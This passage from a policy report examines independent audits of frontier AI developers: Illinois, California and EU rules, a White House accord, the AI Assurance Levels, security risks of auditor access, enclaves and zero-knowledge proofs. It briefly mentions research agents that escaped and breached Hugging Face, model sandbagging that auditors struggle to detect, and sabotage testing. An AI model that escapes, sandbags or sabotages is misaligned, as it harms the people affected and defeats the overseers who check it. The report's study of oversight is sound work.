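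There are good arguments against such a broad reading. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's computers is acting in the real world, but the Act's definition of such testing seems to describe planned trials rather than escapes.

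A court could decide that OpenAI's duties covered only one of the two models used in the Hugging Face breach. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never released, and the case for the exemption is strongest for that model. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose system card OpenAI published that same week.

### The White House accord

The companies have also promised outside audits without a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Under the four layers of control quoted in the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an independent "auditor or evaluator" assess whether it all works as intended, and have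 an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it.

On 3 December, officials met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and agreed some dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

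Under these deadlines, a company could hire an auditor a month before the company has written the standards it will be audited against. If the auditor helps to write them, it will later judge its own work, which the rules of California's register will forbid for covered audits.

It's unclear whether OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors satisfy the promise to hire an auditor. Those assessors are mostly examining particular claims, tests or training runs, while the accord describes a check of whether a company's controls work.

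| | Illinois | California | EU | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Required every year | Voluntary | At the Commission's discretion | Promised |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The company that wants an audit | The Commission | The developer |
| Who receives the findings | The public and the state, with redactions | No general duty to publish | The Commission | The developer's board committee |
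| Penalty for refusing | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Starting date | January 2028 | Auditor register due by January 2029 | August 2026 | Auditor hired by the end of 2026 |

### Bills in Congress

Federal law could eventually replace some of these promises with legal requirements. The news site Transformer described three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. A separate U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft from June,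 the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. As of early December, none of these proposals had become law.

### The case against compulsory audits

Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of startups and small AI companies, objected that the Illinois audit would be an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. He expected them to spend scarce capital on lawyers and lobbyists, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). But the revenue threshold excludes almost every startup. A small company could still bear the cost of an audit if its customers began to demand one from everyone. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, accepts in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that assessments too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market.

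Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania argued in a statement to Capitol News Illinois that requirements for transparency, testing and auditing are modest compared with the scale of the technology, particularly when companies can't reliably predict or control how their systems behave.

The worry about leaks is better founded. An auditor with unredacted safety documents might learn how to defeat a model's safeguards, or pass one developer's methods to a competitor that hires the same firm. The Illinois rules on copying and on-site reading address these risks, and lawmakers added protections for proprietary information after companies and others raised concerns. The remaining risk is a better reason to screen auditors carefully than to have none, since developers already show confidential material to some outsiders when it suits them.

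Different state rules could also duplicate work. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's bills because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing, Xinhua reported. California and Illinois have both tried to limit duplication. California's agency must, where practicable, accept audits that meet substantially similar requirements elsewhere. Illinois will let a developer comply through a federal law instead if that law requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict, but no such federal law exists yet.

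TechNet, another technology trade group, raised probably the most serious objection. Its representative Ninia Linero told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards or certifications, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those standards are still mostly unwritten for frontier AI. Two auditors could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a company had "substantially complied".

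Auditing a company against its own framework reduces the problem, since it's easier to establish whether a promised test took place than whether a model is safe, but it also makes a clean report less informative. Desai warns that customers might mistake narrow findings for a general endorsement of the system. Desai also says the White House accord leaves even more undefined, including who qualifies as an auditor and what counts as independence.

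There may also be too few people who can do the audits. METR has only a small staff, and six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could perform the audits. Accounting firms could plausibly check whether a company followed its procedures, as they do in other industries, but fewer accountants could judge whether a test was good enough to detect sabotage. Illinois allows an audit firm to hire such experts on contract, but they would often come from the same small group of organizations that developers already use.

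Illinois lawmakers moved the start of audits from 2027 to 2028, which gives auditors more time to recruit and train staff. California's criteria for recognized auditors are due by the day the Illinois audits begin, and Newsom's order may bring them forward. Illinois companies could then use the published criteria to choose an auditor, though they would not have to.

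## Proposals for confidential access without publication

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside experts examine a company's confidential material and publish only their conclusions. Their plan includes a four-level scale to show readers how much an audit established. Readers would need such information in Illinois, where, from 2028, two companies could both pass an audit even if one auditor spent three weeks reading documents and the other spent six months rerunning tests.

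### Why publication is not enough

Suppose a developer announces that its new model passed its biological-risk tests, which measure whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. To check this, an outsider would want to read the questions, the model's answers and the grading rules. But the questions and answer key may contain dangerous information, and if the developer published them, they could end up in a later model's training data. Most readers also couldn't tell a workable laboratory method from a plausible mistake, so they would have to rely on grading by the developer, which wants to release the model.

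Brundage and colleagues conclude that independent experts need confidential access to unpublished material. They expect this need to grow, because companies may keep more dangerous models for internal use and publish less about their safeguards. Accurate information about one product can still mislead, because the company may be running other versions with fewer safeguards.

This is a good argument for keeping some facts private, but it doesn't show that companies have chosen the right ones. Brundage and colleagues themselves write that legitimate reasons fall far short of explaining why companies report so little about outside assessments.

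### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are for developers of "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Each level adds to the access at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor checks | Confidence in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, including its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities, using the auditor's own tests; obvious gaps in safeguards | No glaring problems, if the company's statements are true |
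| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months or longer | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff interviews | Whether the company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Weights, training data and internal safety messages; any system or decision | Major training runs and releases, as they happen | Can expose most concealment, if the monitoring works |
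| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware; short-notice inspections | Whether the company is deceiving its auditors | Should hold even against a determined, well-funded cheat |

The levels describe the auditor's certainty rather than the company's safety, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, a group that might be defined as companies that produced a system less than three months behind the best within the past year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among its first examples. They expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4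 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

The paper calls the access at AAL-1 "black-box", but that access includes the model's written reasoning and word probabilities, which the paper elsewhere classes as grey-box.

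### One claim at each level

At AAL-1, an auditor checking the biological-risk claim would switch off the model's filters and ask it questions the company had never seen. After three weeks, the auditor might report finding no evidence that the model could give serious help with a weapon. The auditor would still be relying on the company's account of how it ran its own tests.

At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun some of the company's tests, read the logs and compare the tested model's answers with those that customers get. If the company's graders had misjudged 2 per cent of a large set of answers, an auditor who rechecked 50 at random would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and rechecking 150 would raise that to 95 per cent. But if someone had deleted the worst answers beforehand, sampling the rest would not reveal the deletion. The auditor would also look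 for sandbagging, though the UK AI Security Institute's blind audit showed how hard that is to detect.

At AAL-3, the auditor could find out whether staff had trained the model on similar questions, and whether an update after the test had changed its abilities. The auditor would also compare the company's total computing power with the amount its declared work used. Suppose the company had 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and could account for 97 per cent of them from its records. The remaining 270,000 chip-days would limit the size of any secret training run, but would still be more than enough to fine-tune an existing model on virology papers.

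At AAL-4, the auditor would assume that the company might falsify those records. Several independent teams would check them against evidence from the chips, take some chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

Even then, the auditor might confirm only that the model passed an easy test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge whether a test measures the real danger, but they acknowledge that there are no widely accepted criteria for doing so yet.

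The levels would not apply to the firm behind the hiring assistant, because it builds on someone else's model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. That claim is too strong for some tests, such as the four-fifths check, which needs only the assistant's decisions.

### The security risks of giving auditors access

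*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines what could go wrong when developers give outsiders access to their models. The researchers work with RUSI, a British defence think tank, and drew on workshops and interviews with 39 experts, including AI company staff. Google supported the project, which covered only closed models.

They describe seven risks. Someone could steal the model, learn enough about its training to build a similar one, tamper with it, or get around its safeguards. Confidential material could also leak by accident, an attacker could steal an evaluator's password, or an account could stay open after the evaluation ends. Hurel and colleagues rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk. These are some of their ratings:

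| What the evaluator can do | Model theft | Tampering | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Medium | – | Low |
| Read its weights and activations | High | – | High |
| Change its weights or safeguards | Medium | High | Medium |
| Read its training data | – | Medium | High |
| Read its test results | – | Low | High |

They consider the ability to change the model the riskiest kind of access overall. This is a problem for auditors, because in the experiments on access, fine-tuning was one of the more promising ways to expose hidden abilities. A developer could let an auditor fine-tune an isolated copy, which would protect the version that customers use.

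Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and readers could easily mistake them for the risk that an auditor would add. For example, they rate querying the model as a "high" risk for defeating safeguards, but anyone with an ordinary account can already query a public model.

Few of the cited incidents involved evaluators. The closest is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA. Meta had sent the model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, after which Meta could not recall the copies. The leak is a good reason not to send auditors a downloadable file, but auditors can work with a model's weights without receiving a copy.

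### Ways to make access safer

The simplest method is a reading room at the company, where auditors use its computers and leave the documents behind. Companies use similar "clean rooms" before mergers, when a small team reads a competitor's records but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. METR and Redwood worked under comparable conditions when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system. A reading room mainly requires people's time, including that of the company's escorts. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* still lists as open questions whether auditors should work on site and whether companies should lend them laptops. Auditors can't use a reading room to prove that the company has given them every relevant document, and other experts can't recheck the evidence because it never leaves the building.

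With staged access, a company first gives evaluators the access a particular question requires, then grants more as the work proceeds. Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords that expire automatically, logs of each session and limits tied to the purpose of the evaluation. OpenAI's vetted programme for security professionals is a working example, but only for cybersecurity. Staged access is probably easy to implement, since companies already manage their employees' accounts this way. However, evaluators can't establish anything about material the company hasn't yet released to them, and the company can stop at a stage that suits it. Apollo's dispute with OpenAI over "initial access" shows how soon that can become a problem.

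A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, can let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. Both parties first check evidence from the chip that the enclave will run only the program they agreed on. The developer then loads an encrypted model, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions. The program runs the questions through the model, grades the answers and releases only the agreed result, such as a total score. Because the developer never sees the questions, it can't train the next model on them.

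Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia H100 chips with PySyft, a software framework from the non-profit OpenMined. According to Brundage and colleagues, these tests used only small models that were not in commercial use, and the method must become much more efficient before it can handle frontier models. They give no cost for it. Cai and colleagues found that hardware attestation barely slowed a model down, but that model was also small.

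An auditor can't confirm that the model inside an enclave is the one customers use without comparing digital fingerprints of the two. Both sides also have to trust the chip. Hurel and colleagues list side-channel attacks among the threats to the computers that run models. In such an attack, someone infers secret information from clues such as timing or power use.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would not need to trust an auditor with the model's weights. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint that is tied to the exact weights but does not reveal them. It then runs the model on a question and produces a mathematical proof that those weights gave the answer. Anyone can check the proof, and if the developer secretly changes the weights, they will no longer match the commitment.

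Researchers are working on proofs of properties such as privacy and fairness. Brundage and colleagues do not estimate the cost of these proofs either, but say that they need too much computing power for practical use at scale. A proof also covers only the calculation. The developer of the hiring model could prove that the model treated men and women equally on 1,000 résumés, but if the developer had chosen those résumés, the result might not hold for real applicants. A proof also cannot show that no other model exists, so Brundage and colleagues also want rewards for whistleblowers.

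### Weighing the reasons for secrecy

Trade secrecy justifies withholding information from competitors more than from auditors, since companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers. However, an auditor who works with several developers could still pass one's ideas to another. IBM's near-full disclosure suggests that many developers could also publish more. IBM may have less to protect than a company that sells access to a closed model, because it releases its model's weights, but Meta and DeepSeek also released theirs and disclosed far less.

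Security is the strongest reason for withholding some information, such as the weights of a closed model, ways around its safeguards and detailed accounts of how it might help with a weapon. Export controls may prevent some foreign auditors from seeing such material. But a company could safely disclose which version it tested, how many attempts it allowed and who the outside testers were. Attackers would gain little from these facts, and readers need them to interpret the result.

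Privacy is a good reason to withhold raw conversations, job applications and medical recordings, but a poor one to withhold error rates for large groups of people. Where the law prevents an auditor from reading the records, an enclave might be able to count the errors without showing the records to anyone. But confidential access can't help if the company has already deleted the records, as Nabla did with most of its recordings.

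Legal exposure is the weakest of these reasons, because some of the people suing will have good claims. Confidential access also helps least with this problem. An auditor might confirm that a novelist's book was in the training data, but the novelist would never find out if the auditor's contract kept that finding secret. The company could still cite a favourable audit in its defence. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone else worse off.

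### Auditors whom the companies choose and pay

If the evidence stays secret, the public has to trust the auditor, and in most current arrangements the company chooses that auditor and may also pay them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's law on hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A firm can therefore have a valid audit of its hiring assistant without applicants being any better off.

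Brundage and colleagues take this objection seriously and cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the auditor had a great deal to lose by upsetting its client. In other fields, rules treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. Such a limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are few clients, and an auditor with six equal clients would get 17 per cent of its income from each.

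Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, large customers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay for audits instead of the audited company. Insurers need accurate estimates of risk, so they have less reason to want a flattering report. But an insurer mainly cares about losses it has agreed to cover, and might not pay to investigate discrimination that its policy excludes. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one funding model, because there is little evidence about which works best. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026, but Anthropic is still paying Accenture directly. At AAL-3, they would forbid the audited company from paying at all.

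They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one the US created for financial auditing after Enron. It could have another auditor repeat the work with the same access, and withdraw the original auditor's accreditation if the audit was poor. This is probably their best answer to the objection, since the public would no longer depend on one firm's word. But the body would need government backing, which could take years. Desai argues that, in the meantime, auditors should disclose business ties before they start and submit to independent quality reviews.

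Brundage has some of the same conflicts. He led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI audits. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage discloses that the money came partly from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, and that five developers had offered free use of their models. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, offers its own certificate for AI agents and could gain business if audits became common. No donor provides most of AVERI's money, and AVERI does not intend to become a regular auditor.

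### Summaries for different readers

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, and the auditor would state that the summary is fair. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over redactions. METR has done something similar by reading Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report and commenting publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

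*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should decide what to publish by asking what decision each reader has to make. Investors need to know about financial risks, governments about effects on society, and civil society groups about harm to people. A benchmark score may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope consults for it. The organization has drafted recommendations for this kind of reporting.

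Tailored summaries would be easier to use than one long document, but they would give a company more chances to leave out awkward facts. Every version should therefore state who paid for the audit and what the auditor asked to see but didn't get. Brundage and colleagues add that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

For the hiring assistant, a regulator might need the full report, and an employer would need to know which versions and settings the auditor tested. A rejected applicant would need each group's selection rates and the dates they cover. The firm could publish those rates without revealing anything about the model's weights, its training data or any other applicant.
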